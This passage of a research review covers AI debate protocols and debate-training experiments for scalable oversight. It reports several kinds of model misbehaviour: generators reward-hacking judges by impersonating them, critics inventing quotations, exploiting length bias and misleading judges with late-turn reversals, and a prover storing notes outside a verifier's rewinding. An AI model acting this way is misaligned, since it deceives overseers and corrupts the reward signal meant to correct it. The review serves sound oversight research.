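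*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) describes a version of this protocol for human judgements that vary at random. At each step of the computation, Alice states the probability of each possible next result. Bob can accept each probability or stop the debate to challenge it. If he challenges one, the verifier estimates only that probability from repeated human judgements, and whoever was right wins. If Bob never objects, Alice wins.

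Bob can find a wrong step because every step is written out and he can work each one out himself. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, this means Alice can no longer give a summary and expand only the part Bob challenges. For example, a programmer would have to document why every piece of the code works before the review began.

### Probabilities in place of accusations

Prover-estimator debate keeps the summaries but changes Bob's job. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob estimates the probability that each one is true. Alice then picks a subclaim whose probability she thinks is wrong and says whether it is too high or too low. If she is right about the direction, she earns a reward proportional to the size of the error.

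This removes the advantage of obfuscation. Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither debater knows which. Bob gives each a 90% chance of being true. If Alice bets that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 the other time, for an average of zero. Bob now only needs estimates that Alice can't improve on, so he wins if neither of them can find the flaw.

However, a dishonest Bob can use the same trick against a true claim, by denying the conclusion while being only slightly wrong about each subclaim. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if, when each subclaim is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$, the conclusion changes with probability at most $\rho\epsilon$. Rewards also grow by a factor of $\rho$ each round, so that an honest Alice can eventually recover her losses.

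For example, suppose a claim is true if most studies support it, and two thirds of them do. At least a quarter of the supporting studies would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so $\rho = 4$. If only 50 of 99 studies support the claim, a single error overturns the majority, so $\rho = 50$. The protocol rejects arguments that are too unstable, even when the claim is true.

When Alice can provide a stable argument and knows the answers to her own subclaims, training has the right target, because in every approximate equilibrium in which she commits first, she answers correctly with probability above $1 - 5\epsilon$, where $\epsilon$ is an error level fixed in advance. In July 2026, Brown-Cohen and colleagues corrected an error in the proof by changing the definition of stability.

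The amount of computation Bob's strategy requires is a serious limitation. It grows with $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of subclaims in each step, and for ten subclaims this factor is over a billion. Arguments usually become stable by drawing on many pieces of evidence, and these are the arguments for which the protocol requires the most computation.

### An opponent who draws lots

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true. Bob calculates how sensitive her conclusion is to errors. If the sensitivity is above an agreed limit $\rho$, Alice loses at once. Otherwise, Bob picks one subclaim at random, with probabilities from the same calculation, and the debate continues on that subclaim.

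In the example with studies, Bob picks at random among the two thirds that Alice counts as supporting her. If her conclusion is false, at least a quarter of those must be wrong, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking a false subclaim. Over $d$ rounds, the chance of catching her is at least $\rho^{-d}$. With $\rho = 4$ and three rounds, this is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions, each needing one human judgement, would catch a false claim 95% of the time. If every step had 99 subclaims, checking them all would take 970,299 judgements.

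The guarantee is stronger than the one for prover-estimator debate. It holds for every individual question rather than on average over questions, and honesty is each player's best strategy whatever the other does. Li and colleagues also prove that the protocol is close to the best possible. If Bob and the judge can only query human judgement as a black box, together they need at least on the order of $\rho^d$ judgements.

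But Bob barely acts as an opponent, because he doesn't need to know which subclaims are false or anticipate what Alice will do. When the conclusion is a majority vote, a short program could follow his strategy, and the judge could run that program instead of using a second model, which would eliminate Bob as a player. Li and colleagues leave open whether some other protocol could use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

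### Can one expert be enough?

The original comparison between one expert and two understates what one expert can do, because it assumes that the judge only reads a proof. A well-known theorem from 1992 shows that a judge who can also ask random questions can verify any problem in PSPACE with a single untrusted expert. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains that this theorem doesn't carry over to computations that consult a black box such as human judgement, because the method needs a mathematical description of every step. The debate result does carry over, because Bob only has to point to one judgement, which the judge can then look up.

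No method with a single expert can efficiently verify every computation that consults a black box. Suppose a conclusion depends on 10,000 human judgements and changes if any one of them is wrong. If there is one error, a judge who checks 300 judgements at random has a 3% chance of finding it, and the expert has no reason to reveal it. An honest opponent who knows where the error is can point to it, so the judge has to check only that judgement.

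Chen and colleagues show that the opponent is unnecessary if the computation is robust, meaning that its conclusion stays the same even when a small fraction of the judgements are wrong. If the conclusion can survive errors in 1% of 10,000 judgements, a false conclusion requires more than 100 errors, and the same 300 random checks would find at least one about 95% of the time. Robustness is nearly the same condition as low sensitivity in the protocol by Li and colleagues, who note that robustness implies a bound on their measure. Chen and colleagues argue that important conclusions that rest on fallible people should be robust anyway. They also give a protocol for black boxes with a particular algebraic structure, which can be imposed on a database but probably not on human judgement.

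A single expert could still cheat by adapting its answers to the questions it has already heard. In *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding*, Guan, Kalai and colleagues (2026) prevent this by restoring the model to a saved state before each question, so it has no memory of the others. They tested the method with a digit classifier as the black box, modelled on the one in the 2018 experiment. The verifier needed a median of about 76 queries to check computations that made up to 67 million. In the largest case, verification took an eighth as long as running the computation directly, after a one-time preparation step. The guarantee fails if the model can store notes somewhere that the verifier doesn't rewind.

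*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) proposes another substitute for the opponent, in which people digitally sign each judgement they make. The expert can then prove that the judgements it used are genuine, so nobody has to check them again. This saves the verifier's time, but people still have to make and sign every judgement, so it wouldn't help a developer who is short of human labour.

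The same paper contains a simple test of what a second debater contributes. Take any debate protocol and have the judge run the honest opponent's strategy. The result is a protocol with one expert and the same guarantees, because the judge now does everything that Bob did. So the opponent matters only to the extent that the judge can't afford to do Bob's job:

| Protocol | The honest opponent's job | Could the judge do it? |
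|---|---|---|
| Original debate | Find the false subclaim, however hard that is | No |
| Doubly-efficient debate | Work through the written argument and find a wrong step | Only by repeating the whole computation |
| Prover-estimator debate | Give probabilities that this particular prover can't improve on | Only with many queries to the prover |
| Debate with a sensitivity limit | Calculate the sensitivity and draw a subclaim at random | Yes, if the rule for combining subclaims is simple |

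Doubly-efficient debate is the strongest case for a real opponent, because it can catch a single wrong step in a long argument with debaters of realistic ability. Prover-estimator debate also needs a second player that adapts, because Bob's winning strategy depends on which Alice he faces. Both protocols assume that training produces an honest Bob. Chen and colleagues object that developers may have no guarantee that either model is truthful, or that the two are equally capable.

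### Discussion among copies of a model

Researchers also use the name "multi-agent debate" for a procedure without opposed payoffs. Several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and revise their own. After a few rounds, a majority vote usually decides the final answer. The aim is to get better answers from models that are already trained.

In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) ask how much of the benefit comes from the discussion and how much from the vote. They model an agent's belief as a set of weights, one for each possible answer. The agent gives each answer with probability equal to that answer's share of the total weight. After reading its peers' answers, the agent adds one unit of weight to an answer for each peer who gave it.

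Suppose the weights add up to $W$ and the right answer has a share $p$. The agent reads $m$ answers. If the agents who gave them are right with the same probability $p$ on average, it can expect $mp$ right answers, so its expected new share is

$$\frac{pW + mp}{W + m} = p.$$

For example, an agent with 6 of its 10 units on the right answer reads five answers and can expect three to be right. Its expected new share is 9 out of 15, which is still 60%, although in a particular discussion the share could rise as high as 73% or fall as low as 40%. The share is therefore a martingale, a quantity whose expected next value equals its current value. This result depends on symmetry, meaning that the agent's belief equals the average belief of the agents it reads.

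Voting, by contrast, improves on one agent. If each agent is right 60% of the time on a question with two options, a majority of five independent agents is right 68% of the time, and a majority of 101 about 98%. Discussion can reduce this gain, because agents who have read one another's answers no longer make independent errors. If discussion left each agent's accuracy at 60% but always brought all five to agree, the group would be right only 60% of the time.

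In the experiments, Choi and colleagues ran five copies of a model on seven benchmarks and compared three ways of organising the discussion, with two, three or five rounds. Average accuracy was:

| | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| One agent | 72.1% | 62.0% |
| Majority vote without discussion | 76.9% | 72.4% |
| Best discussion | 73.8% | 69.9% |
| The same kind of discussion, five rounds | 70.5% | 67.5% |
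| Worst discussion | 65.5% | 56.7% |

With both models, a vote on the agents' first answers beat every form of discussion on average and took less compute. The best discussion in each case had two rounds. Average accuracy per agent stayed roughly flat from round to round, as the theory predicts.

Much of voting's average lead with Qwen comes from arithmetic, where voting scored 99% and the best discussion setup 76%, and from school mathematics, where the figures were 94% and 89%. On the other five benchmarks, discussion did about as well as voting or slightly better. When Choi and colleagues gave the copies different personas, such as a doctor and a psychologist, discussion scored up to 84.2% on medical questions, compared with 82.4% for voting. With a larger model of 32 billion parameters, voting and the best discussions scored almost the same on the two benchmarks they tried.

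The martingale result also leaves out the weighing of reasons that discussion is supposed to provide. Its agents only count their peers' answers, so a good argument for an unpopular answer has no more effect than a bad one. The flat accuracy in the experiments suggests that the two small models behaved roughly this way, but the theorem can't show that better reasoners would too.

### When exchange beats voting

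*Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (Yoa, Sim and colleagues, 2026) contrasts the martingale result with a more optimistic theory from Hu and colleagues (2025). In that theory, a hidden concept determines how agents respond, and agents use one another's responses to infer it. If at least one response fits the true concept better than it fits any other concept, it can move the other agents towards the right answer. Under some further conditions, the final answer is more likely to be right than a vote on the first-round responses.

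One of Hu's theorems shows only that expected accuracy is higher in a discussion that contains a good response than in one that doesn't. The same is true in the martingale model, where an agent who reads more right answers also ends up with a higher share of right answers. The claim that discussion beats voting depends on the further conditions and on the assumption that agents can recognise a response that fits the truth.

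Yoa and colleagues conclude that discussion helps when some agent has better information than the others. In their method, one agent answers alone and consults a peer only if the probabilities it assigned to the words of its answer suggest that it was unsure. They report that this is about as accurate as full discussion and uses little more computation than a single model.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, break the symmetry by having agents rate their confidence from 0 to 10. They use reinforcement learning to make these ratings accurate and to teach agents to use their peers' ratings. In the earlier example, if right answers count for 1.5 units of weight each and wrong ones for 0.5, the agent's expected share rises from 60% to about 67% in one round. This works only if agents tend to be more confident when they are right, since overconfident wrong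 answers would push the average down.

Zhu and colleagues also propose starting from more varied answers. They generate extra answers and keep a subset with as many distinct ones as possible, which makes the right answer more likely to be present. To prove that this helps, they assume that the chance of success never falls as the number of distinct answers grows. That assumption can fail on easy questions. If seven of ten answers are right and the other three are all different, the most varied set of five contains only two right answers, so the share of right answers falls from 70% to 40%. They nevertheless report that their methods beat both voting and ordinary discussion on six benchmarks.

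These improvements don't rely on opposed payoffs. Yoa and colleagues do ask one peer to act as an adversary, but they are instructing a model that is already trained and gets no reward for succeeding. Zhu and colleagues reward each agent for being right and for accurately estimating how likely it is to be right. An agent trained this way gets no reward for exposing a peer's mistake, which was Bob's only task in the debate about primes.

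## What opposed debaters add in training experiments

In theory, a second debater lets a judge settle questions that it couldn't settle with one adviser. In training experiments, the judge's verdict is the reward for both the generator, which writes the answer, and the critic, which attacks it.

### The critic as a change to the reward

Let $s(a)$ be the judge's score for an answer $a$ read on its own, and $s(a,c)$ the score after the judge has also read a critique $c$. Without a critic, training maximises the average of $s(a)$. If the critic earns reward for lowering the score, the problem becomes

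$$\max_\pi \min_\kappa \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi,\, c \sim \kappa(\cdot \mid a)}\big[s(a,c)\big] = \max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi}\Big[\min_c s(a,c)\Big],$$

where $\pi$ is the generator's policy and $\kappa$ the critic's. The two sides are equal because the critic reads the answer first, so it can pick the worst critique for each answer separately. The generator's reward is now the judge's score after the most damaging critique.

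Suppose the judge gives a right answer a score of 0.7 and a polished wrong answer 0.8. A generator trained on these scores learns to give the wrong answer. If a critic's most damaging critiques lower the scores to 0.6 and 0.3, the right answer scores higher, so the critic has changed the optimum.

Freezing the critic at a policy $\kappa_0$ turns this back into single-agent optimisation with the reward $\mathbb{E}_{c \sim \kappa_0(\cdot \mid a)}[s(a,c)]$. If the critic finds the flaw in the wrong answer half the time and otherwise leaves both scores unchanged, the wrong answer averages 0.55 and still loses to the right one. If it finds the flaw only one time in ten, the wrong answer averages 0.75 and wins. So a frozen critic can be good enough, but a generator that trains for long enough may learn to make the mistakes the critic misses.

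The critic can also harm training. If it can push every score down to 0.1 with baseless accusations, right and wrong answers get the same score and the generator has nothing to learn from.

### Google DeepMind's experiment

Kenton and colleagues trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on problems like those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which stayed frozen. The judge could solve about 66% of the problems itself. The generator started slightly below that level and soon overtook it. One round of debate went as follows:

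1. The generator reasons privately, then writes a solution.
2. The critic, which is the same model with a different prompt, reads the solution and writes a critique. The limit was 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run.
3. The judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. Each player earns its share of the votes, and training updates the shared weights for both roles.

The researchers compared this with training the generator on the judge's verdict alone, and with training it on the true answers. In the first two cases they used the true answers only to measure the results. Peak accuracy on problems held out from training was:

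| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with a critic | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between the judge and the true answers. The researchers calculated a 99.9% chance that debate has the higher peak, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They pooled three runs without a critic and four with a critic, and had one run with true answers.

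The larger difference came after accuracy peaked. With the judge alone, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell, which is reward hacking. The generator learned to add comments to its solutions that impersonated the judge or a critic. It did this about 90% of the time by 30% of the way through training, and almost always by 60%. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500. With a critic, the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the truth held roughly steady for much longer, and accuracy levelled off instead of falling. This later difference matters more than the two-point difference at the peak, because a developer without true answers wouldn't know when to stop training.

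Debate may not be the only cause of this stability. Adding the critic also slowed the generator's training, which would delay reward hacking as well as learning. Kenton and colleagues don't report a critic-free run slowed to match. But the generator trained with a critic didn't develop the same tricks even late in training, although it still took shortcuts and sometimes declared a problem flawed.

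The researchers matched generators and critics from nearby points in training to see whether the players were still learning. The generator improved against a fixed critic for roughly the first 40% of training, and the critic improved against a fixed generator for roughly the first 25%. The researchers saw no clear sign of cycling.

Two simpler changes to the judge's task made things worse. Showing the judge two solutions and rewarding the one it preferred led to faster reward hacking, so giving the judge a second text to read isn't enough by itself. Making the generator write short numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy, and accuracy fell quickly after that peak.

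### A weaker judge and an extra turn

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting it to fewer than fifty words. The generator trained without a critic then hacked the weakened judge very quickly. Adding a critic helped, and letting the generator reply to the critique helped more, so that accuracy nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the stronger judge. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, the reply made no difference.

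This fits the idea that a judge who can't solve the problem has to rely on the debaters. But each extra turn also leaves less training for the original solution, which made up about half of each batch with one critique and about a third when a reply was added. Slower learning could again explain part of the stability.

The extra turn didn't make the debaters more honest. The critic invented quotations and claimed that the generator had misread the question. The generator answered in capital letters and accused the critic of various failings. The first solution, the only part a developer would keep, still improved.

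### Reward against instructions

In the default setup, the critic was prompted to act as an "Honest Broker" that confirms correct solutions and avoids misleading the judge. The reward gave it the opposite incentive, since it received no reward when the judge fully accepted a solution. Early in training the critic often conceded, but by the end it rarely did. Critics trained with a prompt to give the strongest evidence against the solution ended up behaving the same way.

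Training also overrode a prompt instructing the generator to give wrong answers, returning its accuracy to a similar peak as before. Solving the problem was apparently an easier way to earn reward than defending a mistake. A critic told to mislead the weakened judge kept doing so, but the generator's accuracy still improved about as much as with an ordinary critic. Prompts are a mild test, though, because a model that had learned deception in earlier training might be much harder to change.

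In a post about the experiment, Kenton and colleagues say they mostly don't care what the critic says, as long as the generator's first answer is right. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the facts. On this view, a critic can lie without the method having failed. But they were disappointed by the critics' arguments, which often relied on bold type and demands that the judge find a "catastrophic" flaw.

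### Critics that exploit the judge

A critic can hack the judge just as a generator can. In preliminary runs without a word limit, the critic exploited the judge's bias towards long texts by writing longer and longer critiques. It won on almost every problem, and accuracy collapsed. Kenton and colleagues think this is the default outcome of debate training unless something restrains the players. Their word limits prevented it, but a limit of 150 words or fewer may also stop a critic from explaining a subtle error.

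They contrast their results with a concurrent experiment by Wells and colleagues, who also trained a solver and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker judge. In that experiment, the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge, which increasingly rejected correct solutions. When the critic had two turns, it learned to agree with the solution at first and then argue against it in its final statement, when the solver could no longer reply. The published results come from a single random seed.

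Accuracy can rise under a misled judge because reinforcement learning depends on differences in reward. Suppose a right solution scores 0.9 and a wrong one 0.6, so the judge leans towards accepting both. A harsh critic lowers the scores to 0.3 and 0.05, and the judge now leans towards rejecting both. The generator still learns to be right, because the right solution's lead has only fallen from 0.3 to 0.25. If the critic can win against any solution, the lead disappears and the generator no longer learns to be right.

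Kenton and colleagues attribute the different outcomes to the choice of task. They think the model in the other experiment could already solve most of its easier problems, so the researchers had to handicap it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens (word fragments). They may be right, but the two experiments also used different models, judges and prompts, and critics misled the judge to some degree in both.

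The judge limits what an honest critic can achieve. Kenton and colleagues froze the generator and trained critics with access to the true answers. A critic rewarded for labelling solutions correctly learned to spot errors reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct verdict improved only slowly.

Another remedy is to check what the critic says. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic names one requirement that an answer probably fails, such as a particular fact in a biography, and an outside checker tests it. The critic earns reward only if the answer really does fail. If each check gives 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, then

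$$\prod_{c} R(a,c) = \min_{c} R(a,c),$$

where $R(a,c)$ is the result of checking answer $a$ against requirement $c$. Both sides are 1 only if the answer passes every check. With a perfect critic, the game therefore has the same optimum as checking everything, and what the critic saves is the cost of the checks.

For eight-sentence biographies written by Qwen3-8B, the method used 76,800 checks, compared with 438,949 for a method that checked every fact. Its factual precision was also slightly higher, at 0.889 against 0.867. The same tool checked facts in training and in the final test, which may have inflated both methods' precision scores. A critic in this setup gains nothing by writing in capital letters, but the approach only works for claims that something other than the judge can verify.

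### Does the critic have to learn?

Freezing the critic would simplify debate training, because only one model would learn. Kenton and colleagues tried frozen critics accessed through an API, and separately tried allowing draws. Both variants did about as well as training without a critic, or worse. The researchers conclude that training the two players together is essential.

These were preliminary runs, and the paper gives no figures for them. The frozen critics also weren't copies of the model in the main experiment, so their ability or style of argument might explain the result. As with attackers, the missing test would use a critic trained in advance and then frozen.

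The research group Arcadia Alignment reached nearly the opposite result in *Debate with self-play best-of-n optimization* (2026). Its researchers imitated training by selecting the best of several samples, without training any models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, and a weaker open-weight judge scored every pair. Picking the solution with the highest score out of 10 stood in for a trained generator, and picking the critique that lowered the score most stood in for a trained critic. The researchers could therefore strengthen one player without changing the other.

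The experiments used 28 problems in programming, formal mathematical proof and visual puzzles. In programming, selecting solutions by the judge's score alone raised the generator's win rate but lowered its accuracy. Adding an ordinary critic removed this effect. Selecting the most damaging critiques made almost no further difference in any of the three areas. Letting the generator reply raised accuracy in programming and puzzles but lowered it in formal proof.

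The benefit might have come from the extra text rather than the debate, so the researchers also tested the generator without debate but with a larger thinking budget. Debate still did better in programming and puzzles, but extra thinking did better in formal proof.

The null result for stronger critics is not very precise. Selecting more strictly from a fixed set of critiques leaves fewer to average over, so the estimates get noisier where a benefit would be most likely to appear. Arcadia Alignment says the results don't settle whether training the critic is useful, unnecessary or harmful.

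The two findings could both be true. Picking the best of 10 or 20 samples only finds solutions that the model already writes fairly often. Over many steps of reinforcement learning, a generator can develop habits that were almost absent at the start, like impersonating the judge, and carry them from one problem to the next. A frozen critic might therefore hold up under best-of-n sampling and fail under reinforcement learning. *RLAC* also reports that critics work better when they keep learning than when they are fixed, though its outside checker removes the main way a learning critic can do damage.

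A learning opponent doesn't guarantee good results either. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained models in a small version of prover-estimator debate, in which one player breaks up a claim and the other estimates the probability of each part. The players settled on degenerate strategies instead of informative arguments. Guan and Hou attribute this to a mismatch between the incentives at equilibrium and what gradient-based training can learn. However, they started from Llama-3.2-1B, a 1-billion-parameter model that may have been too weak to break up questions about long stories. They also trained the estimator to match a stronger model's verdicts, so it was not learning to beat the prover.

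### One adviser or two

Before these experiments, most work on debate measured how accurately a judge could answer questions after reading a debate. The usual comparison was consultancy, in which one adviser argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk by one of the researchers who introduced consultancy, describes it as a stand-in for RLHF, where a person also sees only the model's case.

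Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about science fiction stories that the advisers could read and the judge could not. In debate, two advisers defended different answers and could show the judge verified quotations. In consultancy, the single adviser had to defend the wrong answer half the time. The judges' accuracy was:

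| | Model judge | Human judges |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 48% | 60% |
| Consultancy | 54% | 78% |
| Debate | 76% | 88% |

More persuasive debaters made the model judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made it less accurate. The second effect arose partly because the judge agreed too readily with the consultant, which *Empirical Progress on Debate* reports it did about 90% of the time. When half the consultants are defending a wrong answer, a judge that agrees with 90% of them can be right at most 60% of the time, even if it disagrees only with consultants who are wrong.

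In *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024) trained the judge to be less trusting, then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model to win debates about similar stories. Training the model to debate raised the judge's accuracy by 4 percentage points, but training consultants to be convincing had no clear effect on accuracy. The trained debaters nearly doubled the amount of text they quoted, while the consultants quoted less and repeated themselves more.

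Their most useful comparison separates the benefit of hearing both sides from the benefit of an opponent:

| What the judge reads | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One consultant | 68% |
| One consultant for each answer, read separately, with the scores averaged | 72% |
| One consultant for each answer, read together | 75% |
| A debate | 77% |

Only the last two points of the nine-point gain involve debaters who can respond to each other or who trained against an opponent. Single-turn debates, in which neither debater could respond to the other, were as informative as longer ones. Most of the gain in this experiment came from having a case for each answer, and one model could write both. The debaters also had to defend answers the researchers assigned, so this training couldn't teach a model to give better answers, which the later experiments tried to do.

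### Is consultancy a fair comparison?

Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, compared debate with consultancy on nine tasks, and debate did better on all of them. But they warn that consultancy is easy to beat because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. When the judge could see everything the debaters could, debate was little or no better than letting the judge answer alone.

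Researchers assign the consultant its answer to simulate a bad case, in which the person giving feedback can't tell right from wrong. In ordinary RLHF, the model chooses its own answer, which can make a single consultant much more useful. Suppose a judge accepts 80% of arguments for the right answer and 60% of arguments for the wrong one. If the consultant is assigned each equally often, the judge is right 60% of the time. But a consultant that chooses its own answer and is trained to convince this judge would learn to defend the right one every time. If wrong answers were more convincing, it would learn to defend those instead.

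The 2024 study therefore also tested open consultancy, where the adviser argues for the answer it would have given anyway, and open debate, where an opponent then argues for the other answer. With an opponent, judges did slightly worse when the adviser was right and much better when it was wrong. The adviser was right on 84% of the questions that didn't depend on a hidden text or an image, so a judge who always agreed with it would score 84% on those questions. That judge would be useless for training because it would reward every answer equally, so catching errors matters more for training than average accuracy does.

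### Critics that may agree

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used open consultancy as the baseline and went a step further by letting the critic agree with the answer. They tested untrained models on programming problems and visual logic puzzles, with the full problem visible to the judge. They scored the judge by macro-F1, which averages how well it identifies right answers and how well it identifies wrong ones. Compared with open consultancy, debate changed this score as follows:

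| Debaters | Judge | Task | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 |

In the first three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the last two, critic and judge were about equally good at this, and the judge tended to summarise the critique instead of testing it. Elasky and colleagues propose that debate helps only if the critic has this advantage and the judge checks its claims. The two conditions always held or failed together, and there were only five pairings, so the results can't show whether both are necessary. As in the earlier work, further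 rounds of argument added nothing.

The use of macro-F1 drew the objection that it favours judges that split their verdicts evenly. If 60% of answers are right, a judge that approves half of them at random scores 0.49, while one that approves 90% at random scores 0.44. The researchers responded by reporting plain accuracy, on which the three successful pairings still gained between 7.6 and 10.9 points.

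They later added mathematics problems, on which the gpt-oss judge scored 0.750 when it read only the solution, 0.682 with open consultancy, and 0.746 with debate. Debate therefore improved on consultancy but not on reading the solution alone. The consultant lowered the judge's score, and adding the critic reversed nearly all of that loss.

Another researcher objected that a critic free to agree is part of a scaffolded grader (a judge with a helper), not an adversarial debate. The team accepted this description and said they had meant to test a collaborative version. They wanted to train models under both adversarial and collaborative rewards. In the collaborative version, the debaters would compete for reward only when they disagreed, and both would lose if they agreed on a wrong answer.

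The objection limits what we can conclude about training from the experiment. Google DeepMind's "Honest Broker" prompt instructed the critic to agree with correct answers, and the opposed reward trained that behaviour away. The collaborative reward might preserve it, but using that reward requires someone to know when both debaters are wrong, which is what the judge needed help with.
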